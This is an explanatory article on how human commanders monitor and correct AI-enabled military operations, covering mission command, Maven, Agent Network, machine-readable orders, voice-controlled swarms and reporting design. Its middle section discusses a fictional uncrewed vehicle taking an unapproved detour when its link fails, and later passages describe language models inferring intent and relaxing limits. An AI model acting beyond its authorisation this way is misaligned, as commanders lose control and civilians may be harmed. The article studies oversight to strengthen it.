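# How human commanders monitor and correct military operations carried out by AI

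## How a commander supervises machines that act on orders

Human commanders supervise military operations carried out by AI by checking that the machines acting on their orders are doing what the commanders meant, and correcting them when they are not. These machines include software that picks out vehicles in drone video, guns that fire on incoming missiles, groups of uncrewed boats or aircraft, and AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions and tools. A person remains responsible for the outcome even as machines do a growing share of the work.

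Most of the vocabulary for supervising these machines comes from two older traditions. Soldiers have always had to direct subordinates they cannot see, and military doctrine records how they try to do it. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise machines that mostly run themselves. In both, the main question is whether the person in charge learns of a departure from orders, and the correction arrives, before harm occurs.

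### Intent, command and control

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. Suppose a naval commander has to escort a convoy through a narrow channel using a dozen uncrewed patrol boats. The intent might be to protect the merchant ships by screening both flanks, so that they all clear the channel by Friday and the local fishing fleet is unharmed. It doesn't specify where each boat should be at a given time.

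In mission command, leaders state the intent and the limits and leave subordinates to choose how to act. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace it back some 150 years to the Prussian army and its *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. It is now NATO's overarching command philosophy, though Western armies differ considerably in how they practise it. Following earlier work by Alberts and Hayes, Hepworth and colleagues list the commander's functions as establishing the intent, settling roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and continuing to monitor the situation and the mission's progress.

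Human subordinates understand much that their orders don't state. A lieutenant who receives the convoy order has trained with the commander and knows without asking that ramming a trawler would defeat the order's purpose. Software has only what its designers and the order provide, so encoding an order for a machine is a problem in its own right. Hepworth and colleagues examined whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles answered "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the people around it.

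Command means setting the intent and carrying the responsibility, while control means adjusting the activity as events unfold. Australian doctrine similarly associates command with leadership and accountability, and control with a narrower authority over execution. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people should move from controlling robots to commanding them as the robots grow more autonomous, and that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" is based on the assumption of simple machines and a micromanaging operator. They have a point about micromanagement, since nobody can steer a dozen boats by hand. But a commander can safely leave the details to the machines only if there is still a way to check whether they have kept to the intent and to change what they do, so some control is still needed.

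### Situation awareness and the shared picture

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose model of situation awareness is the most widely cited in the field, describes three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An officer watching the convoy perceives that boat seven has left its lane on the eastern flank. The officer understands that the boat is following an unidentified launch and that its absence opens a gap beside a tanker. By projecting ahead, the officer learns in advance that the boat will enter a neighbouring state's waters in ten minutes at its present speed, and that the gap will still be there when the tanker reaches the narrows.

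Headquarters try to give everyone the same starting point with a common operational picture, a shared display of the positions and status of forces and other relevant facts. Staffs used to draw it on maps with symbols, and software now assembles it from live feeds. It helps most with perception, since everyone in an operations room can see exactly where boat seven is and still share a wrong idea of why it is there.

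### In the loop, on the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe supervision by the person's position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A person on the loop watches, and the machine goes ahead unless that person intervenes.

The image of a loop comes from control engineering. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a diagram by Thomas Sheridan and co-workers as possibly one of the earliest to show such a loop. A sensor feeds a controller, which drives an actuator, with no human involved. Sheridan's group then added a person who could monitor, operate or reprogram the machine, and called this arrangement supervisory control. The term "on the loop" came into use as automation increased. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, used it at a Senate hearing in May 2026 to describe how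 airmen had moved top-secret intelligence to help Reaper drones and other aircraft avoid Iranian threats. He said AI tools did the routine work while the airmen oversaw it without taking part in every step (Air Force Times, 2026). HeliOps reported from the same testimony that human operators would have needed 20 to 30 minutes for the same transfer.

Wilson and colleagues think the "human in the loop" metaphor does more harm than good, for two reasons. First, people who use it switch between two meanings of "loop". A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you news and does not normally expect you to act, while an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine. Second, they say most decision systems have no return path, so there is no loop to be in. The second objection is weaker for military operations, where drone video of a strike does come back to the people who ordered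 it. The first applies fully, because phrases like "human in the loop" specify who can veto a strike but not what that person knows. An officer who must approve every strike but sees only a coordinate and a label is in the control loop but barely in the information loop.

It helps to lay the loop out in steps.

1. The order goes down. The staff turn the intent into terms the boats' software can act on, such as an area, a time and a rule about fishing vessels.
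2. The machines act. Boat seven detects a launch and follows it.
3. Reports come up, by radio or satellite, at whatever rate the link allows.
4. A person compares the reports with the intent. The comparison is with the purpose as well as the letter of the order, because leaving the lane might be a fault or might be good sense.
5. A correction goes down, and the boat carries it out.

When a person is in the loop, each action waits for them between the first step and the second. When a person is on the loop, the machines keep acting during the last three steps, so any delay in those steps lets the machines travel farther or do more damage. If a report arrives every two minutes, the officer needs three minutes to work out what it means, and the correction takes another minute to reach the boat and take effect, then in the worst case six minutes pass. At 20 knots, boat seven travels two nautical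 miles in that time. A faster link would save perhaps a minute or two, but half of the delay is the officer's thinking time.

### Four kinds of operation

What the person sees, and when, varies a great deal among the operations that people describe as AI-enabled.

A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or priorities for a person to accept or reject. In theory, this arrangement makes mistakes easiest to correct, because the person sees each proposal before anything is done. However, the display doesn't show what the software passed over unless someone designed it to.

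The crew of a defensive weapon that engages automatically make the important decision before it engages. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile, so they choose in advance when to put it in automatic mode and against which targets. They then watch engagements as they occur, with little chance of stopping any particular shot. US weapons policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition, and it covers offensive weapons too.

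Commanders see less detail when uncrewed vehicles work as a group on a shared task. The commander assigns an area to search or a flank to screen, and software divides the work among the vehicles. The commander typically sees the group's progress and looks into one vehicle's behaviour only after something draws attention to it. In a *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed a semi-autonomous swarm project called Swarm Forge among the efforts now in testing. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command needs authorisation from Congress and is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

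AI agents that retask units are the newest case, and there are few public examples. Such an agent would read incoming reports, calculate that a drone is more useful elsewhere and send it there. Unless the design requires approval first, the person sees the change only after it has happened, perhaps with the agent's own summary of its reasons. The person then relies on an account from the software being supervised, whereas a sailor can watch a gun fire. US Army Cyber Command may be closest to using such agents. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a task force there has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts, though this is some way short of fielding the team.

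### Maven Smart System and Operation Epic Fury

Decision support has advanced furthest in practice. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that the US military uses for intelligence, targeting and a growing part of command and control. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to spare analysts sixteen-hour days of watching drone video.

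*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what a user sees. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears on the screen in a yellow box. People remain responsible for validating the labels. When the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and shows the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same interface. Stanley has said that people used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

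AI can greatly reduce the number of staff needed for targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven, matched a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that could draw on more than 2,000 staff. Some of those 2,000 did clerical work that people no longer need to do, but a smaller cell also has fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong.

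The US military used the system on a far larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. The operation began on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire suspended it on 8 April after 38 days, as JNS (2026) reported. The Pentagon dates its formal end to 5 May, according to LaPorta (2026), in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*. The two countries were exchanging strikes again by July, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026).

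In his statement to Congress, Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". Over 38 days, that averages about 340 a day, or one about every four minutes. The pace was faster on the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to CSIS, or about one every minute and a half.

Because many staffs worked in parallel, these averages do not show how long anyone spent on one target, and the figures do not include the number of people who reviewed the targets. "Enabled" could mean that the software found a target, or only that a target somebody else had found passed through it. *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back '40 Years'* summarises testimony in which Admiral Brad Cooper counted over 13,500 strikes, but that total measures something different, the strikes by US and Israeli forces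 together. Stanley told Congress that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and a page later that the time to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. A person has time to think about a target in hours, but if the seconds include the human review, the reviewer can hardly do more than glance at it.

Stanley thinks people and machines make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), he describes a human who always analyses the situation and applies "operational art, context, and legal intent". He did not discuss the school that a strike hit on the first day, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. Research on human-AI combinations in general is less favourable to his view. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and co-workers, which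 found that these combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. A trained targeting staff might do better than that average, but this would need to be measured.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A March memo had ordered its conversion into a formal, budgeted programme by the end of the fiscal year. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. In Europe, Stanley's office and the US command there have replaced the older common operational picture with Maven. Officers checking a proposal from Maven may therefore be comparing it with a picture that Maven also supplies.

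Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn, and he announced that its existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted". When Vincent asked in November, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who now directs Maven (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

### Agent Network

The same office leads Agent Network. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026, with Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, as contractors. The launch release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By that description, Agent Network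 uses agents for decision support and keeps a person in the loop.

The assurance is narrower than it may sound, because an agent that searches thousands of reports and presents three options has left out everything else, and the commander chooses among what remains. Whether the commander can find out what the agents discarded, and why, matters as much as who gives the final approval. The release promises testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding but gives no details, and little information has become public since about how widely commands use the network.

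Agents were already common in the department by then. Stanley told Congress in May that the department's general-purpose AI platform had deployed over 60,000 of them for tasks such as searching the US Code and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

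## Stating an order so that compliance can be checked

To track an agent's performance, a commander needs a standard to compare it with, and in a military operation that standard has to come from the order. Suppose a commander sends drones to look for missile launchers and the software reports that the search is 94% complete. That could mean the drones' cameras have covered 94% of the ground since dawn, or 94% of it in the past hour. The difference matters because a launcher can drive onto ground that a drone photographed at dawn. More data from the drones won't show which of the two the commander wanted.

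Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that evidence testers collect without first stating a claim can satisfy a procedure but doesn't help anyone judge the system. The same is true of reports during an operation, so the order has to name something that a sensor or a log can record, and a value at which it stops counting as compliance.

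### The parts of a machine-readable order

A machine-readable order puts the commander's wishes into a structured form that software can carry out and check. Whatever the format, the order needs an objective, constraints, priorities, a risk threshold, a list of permitted actions, an expiry time and the conditions under which the software should ask a human.

The objective is the result the commander wants, together with a way of measuring it. Constraints are limits the machines may not violate, however much doing so would help achieve the objective, such as a boundary or a minimum distance. Many constraints are easy to check because the software already has the positions and distances.

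Priorities determine which goal gives way when two conflict, and they are easy to get wrong. If an order strictly ranks concealment above speed, a vehicle should accept an hour's delay for the slightest gain in concealment. Commanders usually want concealment to take priority only until the delay reaches some limit, so the order has to state that limit too.

The risk threshold sets how much loss or error the commander will accept, such as how many aircraft may be lost or how doubtful an identification may be. A closed list of permitted actions is safer than a list of prohibitions, since nobody can write down everything a machine shouldn't do. An expiry ends the authority at a stated time or event, so that an aircraft that has lost contact doesn't keep acting on an outdated order.

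The conditions for asking a human cover when the machine must send a question, what it may do while it waits, and what happens if no answer comes, an item that is easy to forget.

### A detour without permission

In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery, and enemy air defences rule out an evacuation by air. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to evacuate the soldier. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slower one partly under trees, and a well-hidden one over steep terrain that might use up the vehicle's energy.

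The commander picks the trees and adds three terms. Concealment comes before speed. If exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, the vehicle must report at once. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation.

The 5% figure lets both sides check whether the vehicle has followed the order to "avoid delay". The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3%, so it sends only a short notice. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, learns that it did not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

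The commander asked for a notification and a recommendation, but did not specify whether the vehicle should wait for a reply. Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly, because the vehicle served the purpose of the order when a limit conflicted with it. Yet they also call the detour "originally unapproved", so they evidently assume that it needed approval. The gap does no harm in this story, but if an armed aircraft lost its link while waiting for permission to strike, and its software followed the same logic, it would fire. Each clause of an order needs its own rule for what to do when no reply comes, and that rule can be looser for an ambulance than for a weapon.

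The story also omits how the order is encoded; its vehicle understands what it hears. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that a real vehicle would need the intent, constraints and available actions in a form a machine can act on. They suggest building this on Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary from Hepworth's earlier work that represents roles, decisions, effects, constraints and justifications in terms that people and machines can share. Another candidate is JSwarm, a compact language for guiding swarms, modelled on the Australian Aboriginal language Jingulu.

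R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment gave machines "Yes and No" ratings against the principles of mission command, and Hepworth and colleagues revise them upwards. They answer yes for commander's intent and mission orders, and agree with Bunker's yes for risk acceptance. They give a qualified yes for shared understanding, which a machine can have only as a working model of the mission, and for initiative, which it can show only within set bounds. Mutual trust stays a no because the machine cannot trust anyone back. The evidence for these upgrades is thin because they rest largely on the vignette, whose writers decide what its fictional vehicle understands.

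### An order for forty aircraft

Suppose a commander orders forty uncrewed aircraft to search 600 square kilometres for missile launchers for six hours, to strike only identified launchers, and never to strike within 500 metres of a listed protected site. The staff then have to turn the order into clauses that software can check. The table shows one way to do this. Figures that do not come from the order are illustrative.

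| Clause | Observable fact that shows compliance | Threshold | Report it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: search 600 square kilometres for launchers | Time since a working sensor last covered each one-kilometre square | More than 60 minutes | Coverage gap, with the square and the reason |
| Permitted action: strike only identified launchers | Images and classification scores in the log before weapon release | Score below 95% on either of two passes from different directions | Possible launcher, with images; no strike |
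| Constraint: no strike within 500 metres of a listed protected site | Distance from the aim point to the nearest edge of any listed site | 500 metres or less | Strike blocked, with the site and distance |
| Asking a human: any launcher between 500 and 1,000 metres from a listed site | A person's approval in the log before weapon release | No approval | Question with images; the aircraft watches and does not strike |
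| Priority: searching comes before following launchers already found | Number of aircraft searching | Fewer than 30 | Request to choose which launchers to stop following |
| Risk: accept the loss of up to five aircraft | Number of aircraft destroyed or silent for more than ten minutes | Sixth loss | Question whether to continue; strikes stop until the answer comes |
| Expiry: six hours after the start | Mission clock and log of weapon releases | 5 hours 30 minutes, then 6 hours | Warning, then notice that authority to strike has ended and the aircraft are returning |

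The commander did not state most of what is in the table. The staff had to decide that "search" means looking at every square once an hour, which gives each aircraft 15 squares and four minutes per square. If ten aircraft break off to follow launchers, the other thirty each have 20 squares and three minutes per square. The threshold of 30 in the priority clause assumes that three minutes is enough, and someone who knows the sensors has to confirm that.

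The staff also had to decide where to measure the 500 metres from. If the software measures from a map pin in the middle of a hospital compound 400 metres across, it will permit a strike 300 metres from the wall. Measuring from the edge avoids this but requires the list to hold outlines instead of pins.

"Identified" is harder still. Requiring a score of 95% can still allow many errors. Suppose the software gives that score to one ordinary lorry in twenty. In an area with 2,000 lorries, a single pass would produce 100 false launchers. A second pass would cut this to five if its errors were independent of the first, but they may well not be, since a lorry that looks like a launcher from the north may also look like one from the east. Even five could easily outnumber the real launchers. A commander who approves the 95% figure should therefore see an estimate of wrong strikes beside it.

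An aircraft can check its own distance from a hospital, but it can't tell how many others are searching or how many have been lost. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a written order for a reconnaissance group into clauses that each machine can check alone and clauses that only a monitor of the whole group can check, since a group can exceed a collective limit while every member keeps within its own. The monitor records separately whether it has found a breach and whether it has enough evidence to tell, and it returns "unknown" when reports go missing. In simulations with communication faults, it gave no false all-clears, while a more ordinary central monitor gave some. In the forty-aircraft search, the display should likewise mark the squares of an aircraft that has gone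 silent as unknown, rather than as searched or missed.

### What resists encoding

The forty aircraft could comply with every row of the table and still fail to achieve the commander's purpose. Suppose the purpose is to stop missiles from hitting a port that evening. In the third hour, the enemy unloads the missiles and hides them in a warehouse. The aircraft keep searching for launchers, strike the empty ones and report full compliance. A lieutenant who knew about the port would have radioed to ask about the warehouse.

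Adding a sentence to the order that states its purpose helps whoever reads the reports, and a language model may make some use of it. But the purpose is hard to turn into a row of the table, because no sensor measures whether the port is safer. The rows contain measurable substitutes for the purpose, which are reliable only while the situation resembles the one the staff had in mind.

The protected-site clause has a similar weakness, since it measures distance only to sites on a list. If medics opened a clinic in a school gym that morning, the aircraft could strike a launcher across the street without breaking the rule. Out-of-date information reportedly also led to the school strike in Operation Epic Fury. An enemy who works out the 500-metre rule can also park launchers beside listed hospitals. Whether to hold fire then or look for another way to stop the launch is a legal and moral judgment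 that the commander can't settle in advance with a number.

Priorities are hard to encode for another reason. Visser (2026) argues in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* that deciding what matters most remains a human judgment because it depends on personalities, politics and relations between states. The staff can rank searching above following at nine in the morning, but that ranking may be wrong by noon if a foreign minister has arrived at the port.

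### The back-brief

In a back-brief, a subordinate restates the plan to the commander before acting. A useful one does more than repeat the order. If the lieutenant had said, "So I'll leave the warehouses alone and look only at vehicles," the commander could have corrected the plan before anyone left. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the vehicle also gives a back-brief, which confirms the mission, the chosen route and the main constraints. But it omits what the vehicle will do if the radio fails, which is what the commander needed to know.

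The nearest machine equivalent is a plan preview. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026), a conceptual paper from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, proposes that software turn a command into a structured statement of the task, then into a sequence of preset manoeuvres, and summarise the planned actions for the operator before any drone flies. For the forty aircraft, a preview might be a map showing which aircraft will search which squares, with every no-strike zone shaded red. A commander who knows the area would notice if a hospital had no red zone around it.

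A preview shows what the software plans to do if nothing goes wrong. The staff can also run the order in simulation against events they choose. They might put one launcher 480 metres from a school and another at 520 metres, add a crane lorry that resembles a launcher, and cut the radio link in the fourth hour. If the software strikes the launcher at 520 metres without asking a human, the staff learn before takeoff that it missed the clause requiring it to ask.

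Software can also request clarification of ambiguous terms, such as whether the 500 metres runs from the edge of a site or its centre. This takes little time or effort, but it works only if the software detects the ambiguity. A language model may instead act on one interpretation without requesting clarification.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system that combines previews with corrections. The software proposes a plan, and nothing flies until the operator confirms it. If the operator rejects the plan, for example because of a sudden gust of wind that the model has no record of, the software treats the objection as a high-priority constraint on the next version. The paper presents this confirmation step as "completely mitigating" errors that the language model introduces. That claim is too strong,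 because an operator who overlooks an error in the preview will approve it.

### Spoken orders and the Orchestrator prize

The Pentagon is paying for software that would take orders like the one above in plain English. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) describes it as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into action by many kinds of vehicle. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, asked for language that "expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His list covers much of a machine-readable order but omits the risk threshold and the conditions for asking a human.

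The challenge is a large step up from earlier trials. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that the Navy's SWARM effort used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies. One is for the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", but it doesn't specify what they should do if one does. A soldier would probably know from the rest of the briefing, but an orchestrator has to find the answer somewhere or ask. The guidance also allows for dropped links and requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour that prevents "false assumptions of control".

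There are no public results yet. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge is complete.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such software misreads an order. The system it tests transcribes speech and passes the text to a small language model running locally. The model has to fit each command into a fixed form by picking one of 13 actions, such as inspect, land or abort, and one of nine addressees, such as "drone two" or "team red". It then adds any parameters and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Anything that fits no action becomes "unknown".

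The software then rejects any action that the drone can't perform in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground. It asks the operator to repeat the command if its confidence score is low, and asks which drone the operator means if several would fit. Critical commands need confirmation whatever the score. Other commands go ahead without confirmation if the score is high enough, and need confirmation if it is between the low and high ranges.

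Ameri and colleagues tried this on synthetic speech in 11 regional accents, and deliberately left the addressee out of some commands. The model got both the action and the addressee right 70% of the time with clean audio and 63% with background noise. Without special rules for words that sound alike, the figures were 51% and 42%. Addressees caused more errors than actions because the transcription turned "two" into "too" and "red" into "read".

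A 30% error rate would be alarming without the checks, which should stop many of the errors from reaching a drone. But the language model that misreads a command also produces the confidence score, so a misreading with a high score will pass unless the command counts as critical. Larger models would probably do better, but field units may have to use small ones because, according to DIU's guidance, the Orchestrator may eventually have to run without cloud access.

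The list of critical commands includes "abort", which makes sense for a survey flight, where a misheard abort wastes the mission. For armed aircraft, it would be safer to stop strikes at once and ask for confirmation before resuming them.

Checks can continue after takeoff. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a language model plans for the drones step by step, using their sensor readings, and ends the mission if the objective is infeasible. *UAVGENT* (2026) describes a system that stores a summary of the user's intent and repeatedly compares the drones' positions with it. The summary records whether an instruction refers to a fixed place, a moving target or a search. This matters for an order like "stay north of the tanker", which could mean a spot on the chart or a position that moves with the ship. But a language model writes the summary, and if it wrongly treats the tanker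 as a fixed point, later checks will approve drones that are holding the wrong position. A person therefore has to compare the summary with the original order at least once.

### Whether software models intent or only matches wording

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is confident that AI agents can receive a commander's intent. Nichols learned mission command in the military and now runs dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby. The agents' mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do, and they follow the intent even when Nichols is out of reach. Nichols reports failing to convey intent at first, then refining it and eventually learning how.

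That experience is evidence, but it comes from a setting where a misunderstanding leads to a bad purchase and the commander can try again the next day. Nichols also points out that the agents' abilities are uneven. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to qualify agents on specific tasks before trusting them with intent.

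In *Team Players*, Strachan is warier of language models as a link between commanders and vehicles. These models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and a small difference in phrasing could change what the vehicles do. Strachan wants any authority a commander delegates to be explicit, limited and reversible, not inferred by the software.

The staff can test the two views because each predicts different behaviour. If the software only matches wording, its plan will change when someone rephrases the order and stay the same when someone changes the purpose behind it. If it models intent, the reverse should happen. For the forty aircraft, the staff could give the same clauses twice, first with protecting the port as the purpose and then with capturing a launcher intact, and see whether the plans differ. Such tests need a measure of success, but nobody has yet settled what it would mean for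 the machine to understand. Hepworth and colleagues concede that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side.

Today's models do much more than match words in many tasks, and their inferences about an order's purpose are worth using. The danger of a wrong inference depends on what it permits. If the software wrongly infers from the purpose that it should hold fire near an unlisted clinic, a launcher may escape, but if it wrongly infers that the purpose justifies a strike 480 metres from a hospital, it may kill patients. The commander can therefore reasonably let the software use its reading of the intent to hold back or request clarification, but should not let it use that reading to relax a limit on force.

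## What the machines report and how the commander sees it

Once the forty aircraft have taken off, the commander cannot see them or the ground below them. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the operator of a distant uncrewed system senses it only through an interface. Supervision therefore depends on what the aircraft send and how the screen presents it. Reports can be false, and a commander can misunderstand an operation even when every report is true.

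### What a useful report contains

Designers call a system transparent when it shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides transparency into three levels that correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the operator sees the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The third adds the outcome it expects, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

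An operator doesn't always need all of this. When time is short, the proposed action and the expected outcome may be enough. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to make people trust a machine more. If the machine is unreliable, a good display should make them trust it less.

The model describes the agent, but a commander needs more information to compare the agent with the order. The table shows what one of the forty aircraft might report a little over two hours into the search. The figures are illustrative.

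| Item | Report from aircraft 12 |
|---|---|
| Goal and action | Following a possible launcher on the coast road |
| Reasoning | One pass from the north scored 96%; the order requires another from a different direction |
| Expected outcome | Second pass in two minutes; 80% likely that the vehicle will then be too close to a school to strike |
| Distance from constraints | 640 metres from the school, closing at 8 metres a second; the limit is 500 metres |
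| Age and source of data | Image from own camera, 40 seconds old; list of protected sites from yesterday evening |
| Link status | Connected; messages take two seconds |
| What it has stopped doing | Searching its 15 squares; the first passes the 60-minute limit in 11 minutes |
| Observed | A long vehicle with a raised rear section, driving south |
| Inferred | The vehicle is a launcher |

At its closing speed, the vehicle will go from 640 metres away to inside the limit in about 17 seconds, so the distance alone can make the situation look safer than it is. The list of protected sites is more worrying than the image, because it can't include a clinic that opened this morning.

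The row on what the aircraft has stopped doing is easy to leave out, since software naturally reports its current task. The order allows the aircraft to follow a launcher. But if nobody takes over the 15 squares, they will go unsearched, and a commander who sees only "following a possible launcher" has no reason to suspect this.

### Observations and inferences

To show why the last two rows should stay separate, Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that maintains the operational picture for a group of warships. When one officer relieves another at the end of a watch, the system passes on both an up-to-date picture and its own inferences from earlier observations, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the two. The new officer starts the watch better informed than officers were before such systems existed, but less able to judge how much of the picture to believe.

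Suppose a slow radar contact leaves harbour at 03:00 and the software labels it a fishing boat. The officer on watch sees the label appear and knows it is a guess, but the officer who takes over at 04:00 sees only a fishing boat. By 05:00 the software may have inferred from that label that the local fleet is at sea and labelled four more contacts as fishing boats, though nobody has looked at any of the five. People going off watch also pass on guesses as facts, but their relief can ask how they know.

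The line between observation and inference isn't obvious, because a machine's observations already contain judgments. The label "Launcher, 96%" is a classifier's estimate of what an image shows. One workable rule is to count as an observation only what a sensor recorded and a person can examine again, and to treat every label as an inference. In Maven, the video would then be an observation and the yellow box drawn over it an inference. The display could give inferred items a dashed outline and remove a label once the observation it is based on is too old.

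Richard and colleagues reason from how such systems work and did not run an experiment, so it is unknown how often officers would be misled. The problem is hard to remove by design because memory that lasts from one watch to the next is part of what makes the system useful. They note that freezing this memory would compromise the capability wanted for the ships.

### Deciding what reaches the commander

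If each of the forty aircraft sends a report every ten seconds, 14,400 arrive in an hour. Headquarters had too many reports long before they had drones, and military doctrine deals with this through the commander's critical information requirements. The joint definition covers whatever the commander identifies as "critical to timely decision making" (quoted in NDU Press, 2024). Some of these requirements concern the adversary and others the commander's own forces. Staff can propose them, but only the commander can approve them, according to Marine Corps University's *2-31 CCIRs*.

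The list is short because each item has to serve a decision, as CIMSEC's *The Currency of Mission Command* explains. The loss of a sixth aircraft belongs on the list because the commander must then decide whether to continue. An ordinary lorry on the coast road can be left off because it wouldn't change what the commander does.

A commander whose list is too literal can still get news too late. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), the US military's guide to good practice, recommends reporting that creates opportunities and room for decision instead of only answering set questions, as summarised in *Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (2020). A report of the sixth loss leaves the commander with little more than a yes-or-no choice, whereas learning that the first three losses all happened over the same valley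 would allow the commander to move the search before losing more.

Even without AI, staffs find it difficult to give commanders the information they need. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO*, which concerns large-scale combat operations, reports that staff processes in several exercises often failed to do so. Software can consistently apply a list of the commander's information needs to thousands of messages, but if the list is poor, it will discard the wrong ones.

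### What silence means

Under reporting by exception, a unit reports only when something departs from the plan or meets a condition on the list. This takes up less of the commander's attention and the radio link's capacity, and fewer transmissions give an enemy fewer chances to locate the sender. But when an aircraft is silent, the commander can't tell whether all is well, the link has failed while the aircraft is sending a warning, or something has gone wrong that the aircraft's software hasn't detected.

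Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier work on alarms. People comply with an alarm when they act on it, and they rely on it when they take no precautions because it hasn't sounded. Reporting by exception requires commanders to rely heavily on the system, but they get little practice at judging whether that reliance is justified, because nothing happens when it is.

A regular status signal solves part of the problem. If every aircraft sends a few bytes every ten seconds, software can flag any that stops sending, without anyone having to read the signals. When an aircraft must stay off the radio to hide, the staff can agree on a time for the next contact and treat a missed one as a warning.

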